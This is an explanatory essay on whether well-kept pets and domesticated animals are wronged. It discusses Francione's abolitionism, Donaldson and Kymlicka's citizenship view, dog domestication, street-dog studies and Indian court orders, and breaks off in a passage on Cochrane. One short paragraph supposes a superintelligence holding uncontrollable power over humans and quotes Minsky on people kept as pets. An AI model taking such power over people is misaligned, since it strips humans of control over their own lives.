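# Are well-kept pets and domesticated animals wronged, and would humans be wronged as the pets of a superintelligence?

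## Whether a happy, well-kept animal can still be wronged

The ethics of pet keeping is the part of animal ethics that asks whether people may keep animals for company, and on what terms. Most of the discussion concerns welfare, meaning whether pets get enough food, exercise, company and veterinary care. Some philosophers also ask whether an animal that has all of these could still be wronged. This question covers domesticated animals in general, which come from populations that humans have selectively bred over generations to live with or serve them. A pet is a domesticated or tamed animal that a household keeps mainly for company. Sheep are domesticated but seldom kept as pets, and a parrot caught in the wild and tamed can be a pet without being domesticated.

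Pets comfortably outnumber children in both the United Kingdom and the United States, on any of the available figures cited here. *Pet Populations* (2024), from the British veterinary charity PDSA, estimated that the United Kingdom has 10.6 million pet dogs and 10.8 million pet cats. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (2025), by the philosophers Richard Healey and Angie Pepper, compares these figures with the country's 14.4 million children. It also counts some 83 million dogs and 60 million cats in the United States, against 74.1 million children. The British totals vary with the year and the method. PDSA's *UK pet populations of dogs, cats and rabbits* (2025) gives 11.1 million dogs and 10.5 million cats, whereas *UK Pet Population* (2026), from the trade body UK Pet Food, gives about 15.5 million dogs. A 2025 study's lead author told The Independent that earlier counts may have missed more than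 four million dogs.

The main example here is Ruby, the family golden retriever William Salkeld (2024) describes in *The ethics of pets*, whose life is full of play, food and affection. Suppose that she is healthy, loved and, as far as anyone can tell, content. Nobody hits her or leaves her alone for days, and nobody will ever eat her. Many pets are worse off, and PDSA (2026) reports that millions in the UK do not have their needs properly met. Cruelty, neglect and slaughter are easy to condemn, but it is harder to say whether Ruby is wronged without them. If she is, then presumably so is nearly every other pet. Otherwise, the problem with pet keeping is that some people do it badly.

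### Harm, wrong and some other terms

To wrong someone is to treat them in a way they could justly complain about, whether or not it makes them feel worse. A person who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even if the friend never finds out and nothing comes of it. A large part of the dispute is whether a dog can be wronged in a similar way. Marielle Forrest (2019), in *The Othering of Pets*, a philosophy thesis on what people owe their pets, assumes that treatment wrongs an animal only if it causes suffering or makes suffering more likely. On that assumption, Ruby could complain only about the risks she lives under. Healey and Pepper think an animal can be wronged in other ways too, since one of their objections is to the reasons people give for having power over an animal, regardless of how that power affects it.

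A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking Ruby wrongs her, while kicking her basket wrongs at most the people who bought it. Most animal ethicists think that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough for moral status. Dogs are not only sentient but also want things, remember things and act to get what they want. The philosopher Tom Regan called such a creature a "subject of a life", and Healey and Pepper apply the term to hamsters, koi carp and geckos as well as to cats and dogs.

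A right is stronger than a claim to have one's interests counted. It limits what others may do to its holder even when crossing the limit would do more good than harm. In Healey and Pepper's example, nobody may test home-made soap on a stranger's skin without permission, however many people would enjoy the soap. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer's early theory, as Forrest describes it, instead gives equal suffering equal weight whatever the species, and the right action is whichever leaves the least suffering overall. It would then be right to kick one dog if that were the only way to spare ten dogs an equally hard kick. A defender of animal rights would say that the one dog has a right not to be kicked, even to spare the other ten.

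The remaining two terms come from thinking about people. An adaptive preference is one shaped by having few options, so satisfying it may not show that all is well. For example, someone who grew up barred from school may sincerely say she never wanted to go. Ruby's liking for her life might be an adaptive preference, or it might be plain contentment. We can't tell which by watching her on the sofa.

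A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they cannot control that power, even if it is never used. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone for years but could stop him at any moment. Ruby's family decides whether she lives or dies, so on this definition she is dominated even though they would never harm her. Whether domination is bad for a dog in the way it is bad for a person is a further question.

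### What the complaint might be about

People who think Ruby is wronged give different reasons. The most familiar worry is about how people treat an animal, including what they fail to do for it. Many countries have laws about this. In the UK, as Healey and Pepper note, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it a crime for an owner not to take reasonable steps to meet an animal's needs. Ruby is treated well by stipulation, so a complaint on her behalf has to be about something else.

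The wrong might lie in Ruby's legal status. She is property, and her family could sell her or give her away. Welfare law regulates how owners treat their animals, but it doesn't end ownership. Salkeld explains that critics of ownership believe that if animals are individuals with rights, owning one makes no more sense than owning a human being.

The complaint might also be about power. A household decides where a pet sleeps, what it eats, when it may go outside to urinate, whether it has young and whether it sees a vet. Healey and Pepper call the power to control another individual's actions "directive power", and they count training as a form of it, along with leads and cages. They prefer the word "guardian" to "owner" because their objection does not depend on property. If Parliament abolished dog ownership but Ruby stayed in the same house with the same people, those people would keep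 nearly all of this power.

Finally, the complaint might be about what happened before Ruby was born. Generations of breeders have produced animals that need human care all their lives. Her family did not do this, though people who buy puppies keep it going. Such dependence is not necessarily a wrong. According to Forrest, the philosopher Clare Palmer does not think domestication is wrong in itself, but holds that those who benefit from an institution that creates vulnerable animals owe those animals food, shelter and protection.

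Domestication, ownership and control do not always occur together. At a guesthouse in Malaysia, Salkeld met a cat who had turned up three weeks earlier and stayed. The staff fed him and took him to the vet. Nobody owned him and he could leave when he liked, but he was still a domestic cat living on kibble from humans. A caged wild parrot, by contrast, has an owner who controls nearly everything it does, but its ancestors were not bred by humans.

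### Abolitionism, welfarism and citizenship

Abolitionism is the view that humans should stop keeping and using animals, not just treat them better. Its best-known defender is the legal scholar Gary Francione. Healey and Pepper reach a similar conclusion about pets from their argument about power. Many abolitionists are also extinctionists, who would care for the domesticated animals alive now but not let them reproduce, so that domesticated animals die out.

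Welfarism is the view that keeping an animal is permissible if its life goes well enough for it. Welfarists disagree about how well its life must go, and some set a standard so high that many current owners would fail it.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka defend the citizenship view, which holds that domesticated animals are owed full membership of a society they share with humans. They agree with abolitionists that kind treatment alone does not give these animals what they are owed, but they want the relationship to continue on different terms. Abolitionism is by far the least popular of these positions, even among philosophers who believe in animal rights. Healey and Pepper concede that most of their colleagues think pet keeping, if reformed, is compatible with such rights.

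"Welfarism" is also the name of a theory of value on which only wellbeing matters in itself, so that freedom, fairness and promises matter only through their effects on how well lives go. Singer's theory is welfarist in this sense. A person can accept welfarism about pets and reject the theory of value, for instance by thinking that freedom matters for its own sake in human lives but that a dog has no comparable interest in it. Someone who accepts the theory of value could also want pet keeping abolished because they think it produces too much misery in practice. From here on, "welfarism" refers only to the view about keeping animals.

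### How dogs and cats came to live with people

Dogs descend from grey wolves and were the first animals to enter a domestic relationship with people, towards the end of the last Ice Age and before farming began. Where this happened, and among which people, remains unknown, according to *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues, 2026). The earliest dogs are hard to identify from bones because their skeletons probably looked just like those of wolves, and differences in behaviour, as the University of Oxford (2026) points out, leave no archaeological trace. Researchers had thought that several animals from Belgium, Czechia and the Altai Mountains, roughly 28,000 to 34,000 years old, were early dogs, but their genomes showed that they were wolves.

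*Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports the two oldest genetically confirmed dogs. One lived about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye, and the other about 14,300 years ago at Gough's Cave in England. The oldest dog confirmed before them lived about 10,900 years ago. The two dogs were genetically more similar to each other than to any other dog, although the people at the two sites belonged to distinct populations. This suggests that hunter-gatherers passed dogs from group to group.

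People were already looking after dogs. According to Cheddar Gorge, the visitor attraction that includes Gough's Cave, people at Pınarbaşı probably fed dogs fish and buried them deliberately. A dog buried with two humans at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, from about the same period as the English dog, had suffered from conditions that would have killed it without prolonged human care.

None of this shows whether animals or people approached first. One popular account is that wolves began to scavenge around human camps, and the less fearful ones benefited most. Another is that people took in young animals and tamed them. The evidence that animals approached people first is better for cats. The usual explanation is that African wildcats, the ancestors of the house cat, came into early farming villages to hunt the rodents attracted by stored grain, and the villagers had no reason to drive them off.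 The cat at the Malaysian guesthouse did much the same.

### Whether domestication was a bargain

Domestication was perhaps a fair exchange if some animals came to people of their own accord, as the writer Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild*. On his account, these animals dropped some of their defences and received food and protection in return. Forrest relates his point that people failed to domesticate gazelles but had little trouble with sheep and cattle. In the words of the First Things review *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, these species "pegged their fortunes to human beings". Budiansky thought that humans break the contract only when they leave animals worse off than they would have been in the wild. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott likewise writes of an implicit social contract with farm animals, which industrial farming betrays.

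Clare Palmer (1997), in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, compares the supposed contract between humans and domesticated animals with the social contracts of political philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes, which justify government by the consent of the governed. She grants that both kinds of contract mark a change from one condition to another, in which the parties give up some liberty for safety. But consent is a problem for the animal contract, because no animal ever understood the terms and the parties were never equals.

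Defenders of a social contract can appeal to tacit or hypothetical consent when there is no explicit agreement, and Palmer considers whether either applies to animals. One consents tacitly by taking the benefits, as scavenging wolves might have done. But this argument relies on Budiansky's history of domestication, which is one of many, and the evidence may never settle which is right. Hypothetical consent is what animals would agree to if they could understand the offer. But an offer requires an alternative, and selective breeding has left most domesticated animals unable to live in the wild, so "once in, it is impossible to get out". Hobbes's subjects could at least disobey a sovereign who threatened their lives. Palmer compares saying that Ruby has agreed to be a pet to saying that a person agrees to be human by being born.

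Budiansky also counts the growing number of domesticated animals as a sign of success. Palmer doubts that a species can be better or worse off. She asks whether anyone would think the human species had done well if alien invaders bred enormous numbers of people for their fat and docility. In any case, individuals make contracts for their own benefit, and a dog gains nothing from there being millions of other dogs.

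Palmer objects to the word "contract" because it suggests that animals agreed to the power people have over them. She does not conclude that domestication is wrong, and she thinks it fairly easy to argue that pets, unlike animals raised for slaughter, benefit from the arrangement. Her point about consent also applies to past wrongs. If a wolf's free choice some 16,000 years ago cannot bind Ruby, then the capture of a wolf cub at that time would not be enough to give Ruby a grievance now. Any complaint Ruby has is against the people who keep and breed dogs today.

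The same question now arises about humans because AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain. Such a system might look after people very well while holding a power over them that they could not control. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly said that people will be lucky if the machines decide to keep them as pets.

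## The last two dogs and the case for letting domesticated animals die out

If breeding dogs wrongs them, the obvious remedy is to stop. Gary Francione recommends this even for dogs who would be well cared for. In *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans* (2007), an essay on his website Abolitionist Approach, he imagines that only two dogs remain in the universe. He and his partner must decide whether to let them breed, and can guarantee every puppy a home as loving as their own. He writes that they "would not hesitate for a second" to end pet keeping.

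The guarantee removes the usual complaints, since no puppy would end up in a shelter or on a chain. Anyone who shares Francione's verdict must therefore object to something that a good home cannot fix. The case also differs from Ruby's because she is already alive and the question is how people should treat her, whereas the puppies do not exist yet and may never.

Francione and his partner live with five dogs, all of whom, he believes, would be dead if the couple had not adopted them. Three came from shelters after people had treated them cruelly. Another was born the day after her mother left a puppy mill, a commercial breeding operation. The fifth is a sheltie who is blind and deaf because she was bred for a mostly white coat, which fetches a high price. He calls them "refugees of sorts". People can owe shelter to a refugee without approving of what made her flee, and they can likewise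 take in a shelter dog while wishing that nobody had bred it. In *Pets* (2012), Francione urges readers to adopt or foster as many animals as they responsibly can. In *Pets and Power* (2025), Healey similarly argues that people should do whatever it takes to give existing pets a good life, but should abolish the institution of pet-keeping. On either view, Ruby's family should keep looking after her.

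### The argument in steps

Francione has made his case several times, once with his fellow law professor Anna Charlton in the magazine Aeon. That version caused quite a bit of controversy, as Francione and Charlton (2016) note in *Essay on Domestication and Pet Ownership*. The fullest statement is his essay *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, also on Abolitionist Approach. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

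1. Every sentient being has a right not to be used exclusively as a resource for others, and so a right not to be property.
2. Pets are property, whatever their owners call themselves.
3. Pet keeping as it now exists therefore violates the rights of all pets, including those whose owners treat them well.
4. If the law stopped treating pets as property, they would still depend on people all their lives for everything that matters to them.
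5. People bred them for this dependence and for compliance, and it leaves them at risk in a human world that they do not really understand.
6. It is wrong to go on creating animals in that condition, however kindly people treat them.
7. Domesticated animals have no right to reproduce that would oblige people to let them breed.
8. People should therefore care for the domesticated animals alive now and bring no more into existence.

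The argument about property ends at the third step. Francione compares a dog to a car. The law lets an owner change the oil every 1,000 miles or not at all, and it also lets him cherish his dog or keep her as a guard dog with minimal food and no affection. He has American law in mind, and a British owner who gave a dog so little would risk prosecution under the Animal Welfare Act. But Francione's main test of ownership is whether a person may have a healthy animal killed. As long as owners can do that, he thinks calling them "guardians" makes no difference.

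In *Pets and Slavery* (2016), a reply to the Aeon essay, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks the ordinary idea of a pet already rules out treating it as property. People may carve up their property for fun, but anyone who carved up a pet would horrify the neighbours and, Chappell hopes, go to prison. The example shows that people don't regard a dog as they regard a table, but it doesn't answer Francione's point about killing. Chappell finds it plausible that animals have a right to life, which would oblige society to pay for shelters that don't kill healthy animals.

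Even if Francione is right about property, it doesn't follow that dogs should die out, because a legislature could end their property status without eliminating dogs. Francione recognizes this and imagines a law that requires people to treat dogs and cats much as they treat children, bans guard dogs and show dogs, and allows killing only in circumstances where some people accept assisted suicide for humans, such as incurable illness with great pain. He thinks breeding dogs as companions would still not be acceptable under this law, so his verdict on the last two dogs has to rest on their dependence.

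Donaldson and Kymlicka make a related point with Francione's own comparison between pets and slaves. In the United States, justice for freed slaves meant equal citizenship, not sending them to Africa or making sure they had no descendants. Francione finds the analogy arguably racist, and he also thinks it fails, because a freed person can live autonomously while a dog who is no longer property still needs someone to feed her. He is right that the dog remains dependent, but the history of slavery still shows that people can end an unjust form of ownership without ending the line of those who suffered under it.

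### Whether dependence is undignified

Parents control a toddler's day as closely as Ruby's family controls hers, but most toddlers grow up. Francione says domesticated animals live in a "netherworld of vulnerability", belonging neither to the nonhuman world nor fully to the human one. He says breeders have made them servile and their relationship with people can never be "natural" or "normal".

He objects that lifelong dependence is degrading or unnatural, and also that it is dangerous. Donaldson and Kymlicka reject the first objection in their book *Zoopolis* (2011). Bailey's 2013 review, also titled *Zoopolis*, quotes their example of a dog who paws his dinner bowl. People who despise dependence will see a servile animal, while others will see a capable individual who knows what he wants and how to ask for it. The dog's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the servility must come from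 the observer's opinion of dependence. In *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, an interview with the Swiss organisation GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka calls the idea that dependence is degrading "wrong and pernicious", since people depend on one another too.

Bailey also reports that dependence varies in kind as well as degree. A city raccoon lives off people's rubbish but needs no particular person and can find other food. A hamster relies on one household for everything. Many wild animals depend on a single habitat, and a small change to it can kill them. Francione's description of complete dependence fits the hamster well, but it fits the cat at the Malaysian guesthouse less well, because the cat found his own humans and could have left them.

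Donaldson and Kymlicka get some support from disability theory, which questions the assumption that a good life is an independent one. Sunaura Taylor, an artist and writer with a congenital disability, asks in a passage reprinted as *Sunaura Taylor on Disability and Animals* (2013) whether there is an alternative to both exploiting farm animals because they depend on people and leading them to extinction. She proposes that humans and animals recognise their "mutual dependence". In *Disability, Animals and the Environment* (2017), Taylor also doubts that anyone can say what a natural body is. Military pollution in her home town caused her disability before she was born, so she has never had a body free of human intervention. If such intervention showed that a creature did not belong in the world, she would not belong in it either.

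Taylor does criticize breeders, though. She describes Belgian Blue cattle, whose breeders selected for such heavy muscle that the animals have trouble walking and the cows cannot give birth without a caesarean. Francione makes the same complaint about dogs and cats bred for looks that damage their health. Such breeding hurts the animals, so we can object to it without a theory of what is natural. But this is a reason to stop producing those breeds, and it doesn't apply to healthy mongrels.

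In reply to the comparison with disability, Francione agrees that it would be wrong to disregard the dignity of disabled people, but he thinks their dependence is of a different kind. They belong to societies that have decided to care for vulnerable members, and they have rights they can enforce if the care becomes harmful. Nobody made them dependent in order to make them submit. He also points out that societies spend a great deal on helping disabled people live as independently as they wish, so trying to reduce dependence need not mean thinking less of the people who are dependent.

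He then asks his critics to imagine humans designed by a laboratory to be dependent for life, so that they can serve as companions or do household jobs. He guesses that most people would reject this absolutely. If so, why is it acceptable to produce dogs for company?

This question supports Francione's case better than anything he writes about nature. Donaldson and Kymlicka can accept part of the argument, since they also believe that domestication was an injustice. Kymlicka condemns the motive, which was to make animals more useful, and the methods, which violated their liberty. But the laboratory seems repellent because someone designs a person to suit a customer. If such people had existed for hundreds of generations and were having children of their own, hardly anyone would say that the rest of society should stop them so that their kind died out. The last two dogs might resemble either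 case. If people arrange the mating because they want to go on having dogs, that is closer to the laboratory. If the dogs mate on their own, nobody has designed anything, and Francione would have to step in to prevent it.

### Whether people may stop dogs from breeding

To prevent it, he would have to keep the two dogs apart or sterilise them. Donaldson and Kymlicka think abolition would require unjust coercion of this sort, and Healey and Pepper attribute the same objection to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Kymlicka applies it to sheep bred to have extra folds of skin, which carry more wool but harm their health. Some abolitionists would sterilise these sheep so that they die out. Other people would control their breeding to get rid of the folds. Kymlicka thinks both plans violate the sheep's basic rights, including their freedom to move and associate. He might accept an indirect method,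 in which people influence which sheep live together but let each one choose its mate.

Healey and Pepper reply that people cannot live with companion animals without exercising significant control over their reproduction. They leave open how a society should move away from pet keeping, but they think their reply greatly limits the force of the objection. Kymlicka's sheep are an example, since whoever chooses the members of the flock has a large influence on which lambs are born. Dogs and cats also usually have several young at a time, so if every puppy and kitten is to have a home, only a few animals can ever raise a family. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept limits on reproduction for this reason, and Clare Palmer, in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* (2013), remarks that their position on cats is close to that of the abolitionists they criticise.

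Francione answers that animals have no right to reproduce. If dogs had one, so would billions of cows, pigs and chickens, and a vegan world would be overrun with them. This works against an unlimited right, but Donaldson and Kymlicka claim only that people should not restrict animals' sexual and reproductive lives unnecessarily. It is also unclear how much a dog would lose by being unable to reproduce. She may want sex and company without wanting puppies, in which case an operation that spared her sexual life would take little from her.

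A vet who spays Ruby does the same thing to her whether the aim is fewer dogs or no dogs. If one operation is permissible and the other is not, the difference must be the reason for it. The ordinary reason for neutering is that there are too few good homes, and Chappell, who wants dogs to continue, accepts that reason. Francione cannot use it for the last two dogs, because his example guarantees good homes for all their puppies. He has to say that the puppies' lives in those homes would be objectionable enough to justify sterilising their parents.

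### Whether the puppies lose anything by not being born

Chappell thinks preventing such lives does no animal a favour. He argues that a right must serve some possible interest of whoever holds it. Francione and Charlton ought to agree, since one of Chappell's readers quotes them describing a right as "a way of protecting an interest". But the only way to honour a puppy's supposed right against domestication is to make sure the puppy never exists. Chappell compares this right to a human right not to be exposed to oxygen.

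Chappell also disputes the likeness to slavery. Slavery is terrible, he argues, because it is so contrary to slaves' interests, and even an imaginary happy slave loses the chance to develop the capacity to run his own life by reason. A dog has no such capacity, he says, so a good home does not stunt her development. Healey and Pepper deny that only rational planners have an interest in controlling their lives, and if they are right, the supposed right does protect something. A reader who signs as Vanitas objects that an animal may flourish by living as its species characteristically does, and that a cat who never mates, hunts or raises kittens does not live a fully feline life. Chappell answers that behaviour can be characteristic of a species without being good for the animal, though it may point to a strong desire. In any case, he says, the objection would apply only to some ways of keeping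 pets.

Chappell sometimes goes further and writes as if existence were better for a pet than non-existence. He imagines giving pets the understanding to choose, and expects that the well-treated ones would choose to exist. But although a dog who exists can be glad of it, if she had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. Palmer found a similar problem with the hypothetical consent of domesticated animals. Another of Chappell's readers, who shares his low opinion of the Aeon essay, doubts that non-existent beings have an interest in coming into existence. Kymlicka says that no potential species has a claim of justice to be created.

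Many people believe that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless, but would do wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but misery. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. If it is correct, the happiness of future puppies is no reason to let the last two dogs breed. Those who reject it can say that happy lives make the world better, even though nobody misses out if those lives never exist. But they then seem to have a reason to produce as many happy dogs as people can house, and more happy children too, which is a lot to accept to keep dogs from dying out.

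Chappell can answer Francione without settling this. If there is no reason to create happy dogs, people may let dogs die out, but they may also let them continue. Francione claims that letting them continue would be wrong. To support that claim, he has to show that bringing puppies into existence wrongs them, which raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living.

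People may also regret the loss of dogs as a kind. Kymlicka does not think that species have claims of justice, but he would see the extinction of cows as a tragic loss, like that of pandas. Francione replies that preserving diversity would not make domestication acceptable, and that people who care about diversity should protect the animals' wild relatives, which for dogs are wolves.

### Animals that nobody can look after well enough

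Outside the thought experiment, nobody can guarantee good homes. This matters a great deal to the philosopher Frauke Albersmeier, who defends a qualified extinctionism without relying on dignity or nature. She asks whether people can meet the needs of animals who depend on them heavily. The lack of a shared language makes those needs much harder to meet. A dog cannot tell anyone that her owner neglects her, and even a devoted owner may misread what she wants. Albersmeier considers a chip that would send data about an animal's vital functions to the authorities. It might reveal pain or thirst, but it could not show whether the animal's life was going well.

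She concludes that as long as society cannot protect the basic interests of domesticated animals, people should stop them from breeding, even if the animals die out before things improve. She compares the situation to that of refugees in a camp who want children. They don't know how long they will be there or what would become of a child, so they might reasonably decide against having one. Other people can advise the refugees and leave the choice to them, but nobody can advise a dog, so people must decide for her and then for any puppies she has. Albersmeier also thinks that preventing births is the safer choice. If it is wrong, it harms only the animals who did not get to breed, whereas wrongly allowing births may harm one generation after another.

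That reckoning leaves out the puppies who would have lived like Ruby. According to the procreation asymmetry, it should, because their happiness is no reason to create them, while the misery of others is a reason not to create more. Chappell would count the good lives too, so the conclusion would depend on how many there are and how bad the bad ones get. Albersmeier's case is therefore strongest for the animals with the worst prospects. It is hard to see why anyone should breed more Belgian Blues, or more dogs where shelters already kill healthy ones for lack of homes. She accepts that stopping reproduction becomes less urgent as protection improves, and she would treat the animals already alive as citizens in the meantime. But she thinks the most dependent animals would remain too vulnerable even in the society that Donaldson and Kymlicka want. That is harder to believe of a dog like Ruby,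 whose family mostly understands her.

### What is left of the argument

A right not to be property would end the buying and selling of dogs and the killing of dogs for convenience, but it would still leave the last two free to have puppies. The case for extinction therefore needs the claim about dependence. That claim fails if it means that a dog's life is degrading or unnatural, but the danger in being dependent is real. *The Ethics of Keeping Pets*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, bases its whole objection on that danger, arguing that a pet is permanently vulnerable to harm and exploitation and that people have a duty not to put anyone in that position.

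Danger of this kind is a good reason not to breed animals that people cannot protect, and it probably makes much of the present pet trade wrong. It gives much weaker support to Francione's verdict on the last two dogs, because he assumes their puppies would have the best homes anyone could offer. Those puppies would still spend their lives under the control of people they did not choose and could not overrule. If that wrongs them even when nobody misuses the control, Francione may be right about the two dogs, though for a reason closer to Healey and Pepper's than to his own argument about property.

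## Street dogs and the view that a good life is enough

Ruby's family controls nearly everything she does, and comparing her with dogs whom nobody controls makes it easier to judge what she loses. Free-ranging dogs live among people without an owner's supervision, and they make up about 80% of the world's dogs, according to Nandi, Aditya and colleagues (2025) in *Food, Affection and Gaze*. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare and Capturing Data in Digital Format* estimates that India alone has about 62 million street dogs and 14 million dogs with owners. A street dog in Kolkata decides where to sleep, which dogs to live with and whom to beg from. She also has to find her own food and cross busy roads, and she will probably never see a vet.

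A welfarist weighs these things against each other. On this view, if Ruby's life at home goes well enough for her, she has no complaint about missing the freedom of the street.

### How street dogs live and die

Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues (2016), in *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans*, followed 364 pups from 95 litters in West Bengal until the age of seven months, when dogs can breed. Between 2010 and 2015, observers walked the roads of seven areas at least twice a day and recognised each pup by its coat. Half the pups had gone within 82 days, and only 19% were still there at seven months.

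People had a part in 63% of the losses, by running pups over, poisoning them, beating them or carrying them off. Natural causes such as disease accounted for another 32%, mostly among the youngest pups, who rarely left the den.

Not all the missing pups died. Paul and colleagues counted a pup as dead if somebody took it away, because it had left the breeding population. Some of these pups became pets, though people abandoned most of them, and abandoned pups usually starved. Many of the older pups went missing at an age when young dogs start to leave home. So the true death rate was lower than 81%, but probably still very high. *Technology for Improving Street Dog Welfare* cites Indian studies in which only 18% of pups survived a year and spayed females lived for 3.8 years on average. A golden retriever like Ruby typically lives past ten.

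But since people cause so many of these deaths, we can't tell from the numbers how a free dog would fare among kinder neighbours. Salkeld hopes for a "free roaming" model, in which cats and dogs have no owners but can count on people for care. He reports that many people in Türkiye keep a tab at the vet for stray cats who have chosen to live with them. He admits that a quarter of outdoor kittens die within six months, and that cities would have to become far more hospitable to animals before the model could work. Until then, a dog who moves from the street to a good home will live years longer but have much less control over how she lives.

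### Whether street dogs want human company

Dogs might accept this exchange if they could. Researchers have tested a small part of the question by offering street dogs food and affection.

In *Free-ranging dogs prefer petting over food in repeated interactions with unfamiliar humans*, Bhattacharjee, Sau and colleagues (2017) gave 103 adult dogs a choice between taking food from a stranger's hand and taking it from the ground. Bhattacharjee recounts in *Love paves the path for a strong dog-human bond* that 63% chose the ground. The researchers then patted some of the dogs three times on the head and immediately tested them again. These dogs came more quickly but still avoided the hand. Over about two weeks, the researchers repeatedly petted one group and gave another an extra piece of food. The petted dogs became friendlier towards the experimenter in a way that the dogs given extra food did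 not.

In an experiment by Nandi and colleagues, food was better than petting at getting street dogs to stay or come back. They called 150 dogs and gave each one that came one of five things: raw chicken, a biscuit, six strokes on the head and neck, eye contact, or the mere presence of an unfamiliar woman. A dog that stayed or came back could have the same thing up to three times. The odds of getting more rewards were about 11 times higher with chicken than with the woman's presence alone. Petting made no clear difference to those odds, though the petted dogs were friendlier while they were there. *Dog–Stranger Interactions Can Facilitate Canine Incursion into Wilderness* also reports that free-ranging dogs followed strangers on long walks mainly for food.

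The results are compatible, because a hungry dog may prefer chicken to a stranger's hand today and still come to trust the person who pets her every few days. Nandi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which street dogs preferred food in a single meeting but not over repeated ones. For *The Effect of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction of Dogs* (2020), Lazzaroni and colleagues let free-ranging dogs in Morocco choose between a woman who had cuddled them and one who had fed them. Twenty chose the woman who had fed them, 12 chose the one who had cuddled them and 14 chose neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pet dogs split in much the same way, but the free-ranging dogs had been cuddled for longer beforehand.

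A dog's preference also depends on what she has recently gone without. *Dogs and wolves differ in their response allocation* describes an earlier experiment in which most pet dogs preferred food to petting, while shelter dogs readily switched to the person petting them when food became a little scarcer. The pet dogs had been away from their owners for ten minutes at most but had not eaten for at least an hour. When their owners petted them in an unfamiliar place, they behaved more like the shelter dogs. This suggests that a dog can be attached to her owner without wanting to be stroked all day, and that choosing food over petting doesn't show indifference.

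These experiments are fairly good evidence that many dogs like human company even when they are free to walk away. They don't show whether a street dog would choose to be a pet. Nobody offered the dogs comfort, regular meals and veterinary care in return for being kept on a lead, locked in and neutered, and no dog could understand such an offer. Nandi and colleagues also tested only healthy dogs who showed no fear, which leaves out those most likely to refuse. A street dog's choices also reflect how people have treated her. Bhattacharjee found that young puppies came to him readily, while older ones, whom people had begun to chase and beat, hesitated. If a frightened dog refuses a home, her preference may be adaptive, just as Ruby's liking for her own home may be.

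### What a home can lack

The bioethicist Jessica Pierce thinks people rarely ask whether their pets are happy. In *The Case Against Pets* (Pierce 2024), she calls dogs "perhaps the least captive pets" because they are well adapted to living with humans and can have rich lives indoors. But she says many endure isolation, small spaces, forcible restraint and too little to smell, hear and do. Some captive animals develop repetitive behaviours, such as ferrets pacing their cages, parrots pulling out their feathers and dogs obsessively chasing their tails.

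Pierce writes that about three-quarters of dogs suffer from anxiety severe enough to reduce their quality of life, and she takes this as evidence of what captivity does to them. But she gives no similar figure for street dogs, which have a lot to be anxious about, so we can't tell how much of the anxiety comes from living in a home. Her examples are more persuasive when the cause is obvious, as when a dog spends every working day alone in a flat.

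Pierce's case is much stronger for animals in cages and tanks. In MPR News' *The ethics of pet ownership* (2016), she compares keeping a hamster or a bird alone in a small cage to solitary confinement. She also cites an investigation of a Texas exotic-pet wholesaler, where 80% of about 26,400 animals were badly sick, injured or dead. A welfarist can condemn this treatment as strongly as she does, and it may be nearly impossible to give a parrot a good life in a living room.

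### India's Supreme Court and the street dogs

In India, judges have had to decide how much freedom street dogs should keep. Many people want fewer dogs on the streets. Half of the people Bhattacharjee interviewed in a nationwide survey considered them a menace. According to the science news site Research Matters, 429 people in Mumbai died of rabies in a 20-year period after free-ranging dogs bit them.

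On 11 August 2025, two judges of the Supreme Court ordered the authorities in and around Delhi to round up street dogs and keep them in shelters permanently. Eleven days later, a bench of three judges changed the order, telling the authorities to sterilise and vaccinate the dogs and return them to where they came from, unless they were rabid or aggressive. In November 2025, the court made another exception, ordering the authorities to move dogs from schools, hospitals, railway stations and similar places to shelters permanently.

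The court issued more directions in May 2026. In July it dismissed a petition about cruelty in sterilisation centres, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Rejects Plea Seeking Direction to Prevent Cruelty to Dogs* (2026). The petitioner had also wanted only organisations with a valid certificate from the national Animal Welfare Board to be allowed to run the operations. By September the court had ordered oversight of sterilisation programmes. The campaign group In Defense of Animals welcomed this in *A Turning Point for India's Street Dogs?* but objected that dogs taken from the excepted places still could not be returned there.

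Local authorities have been slow to act. In October, the Delhi High Court said that the public was suffering because officials were apparently not carrying out the Supreme Court's directions (Thapliyal 2026, *Public Suffering Due To Authorities' Failure To Implement SC Directions*). On 8 December, the Supreme Court complained that civic bodies had not complied (Hindustan Times 2026, *Stray-dog attacks*). After learning that a dog attack had left a retired High Court judge paralysed, it asked the authorities in Indore and Surat why they should not pay exemplary compensation (Shrivastava 2026, *Stray Dog Attacks*). The national highways authority has doubts about its instructions to clear animals from its roads, and the court told the parties to meet about them (Choudhury, *Retired HC judge paralysed after stray dog attack, 20 attacked in Surat*). The next hearing is on 20 January 2027.

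The judges were mainly concerned with people's safety, but their two orders also affect the dogs very differently. The first would have taken away every dog's freedom to roam, while the second requires the dogs to be sterilised and returned to their streets. If the shelters were crowded and bare, a welfarist would have good reason to prefer the second order. But if the shelters were excellent, with space, company, good food and a vet, would the dogs still lose something that mattered to them?

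### Cochrane's argument about liberty

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane argues in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (2009) that freedom is good for most animals only because of what it brings, such as exercise, company and relief from frustration. On his view, confinement does not harm an animal that can have these things without being free.

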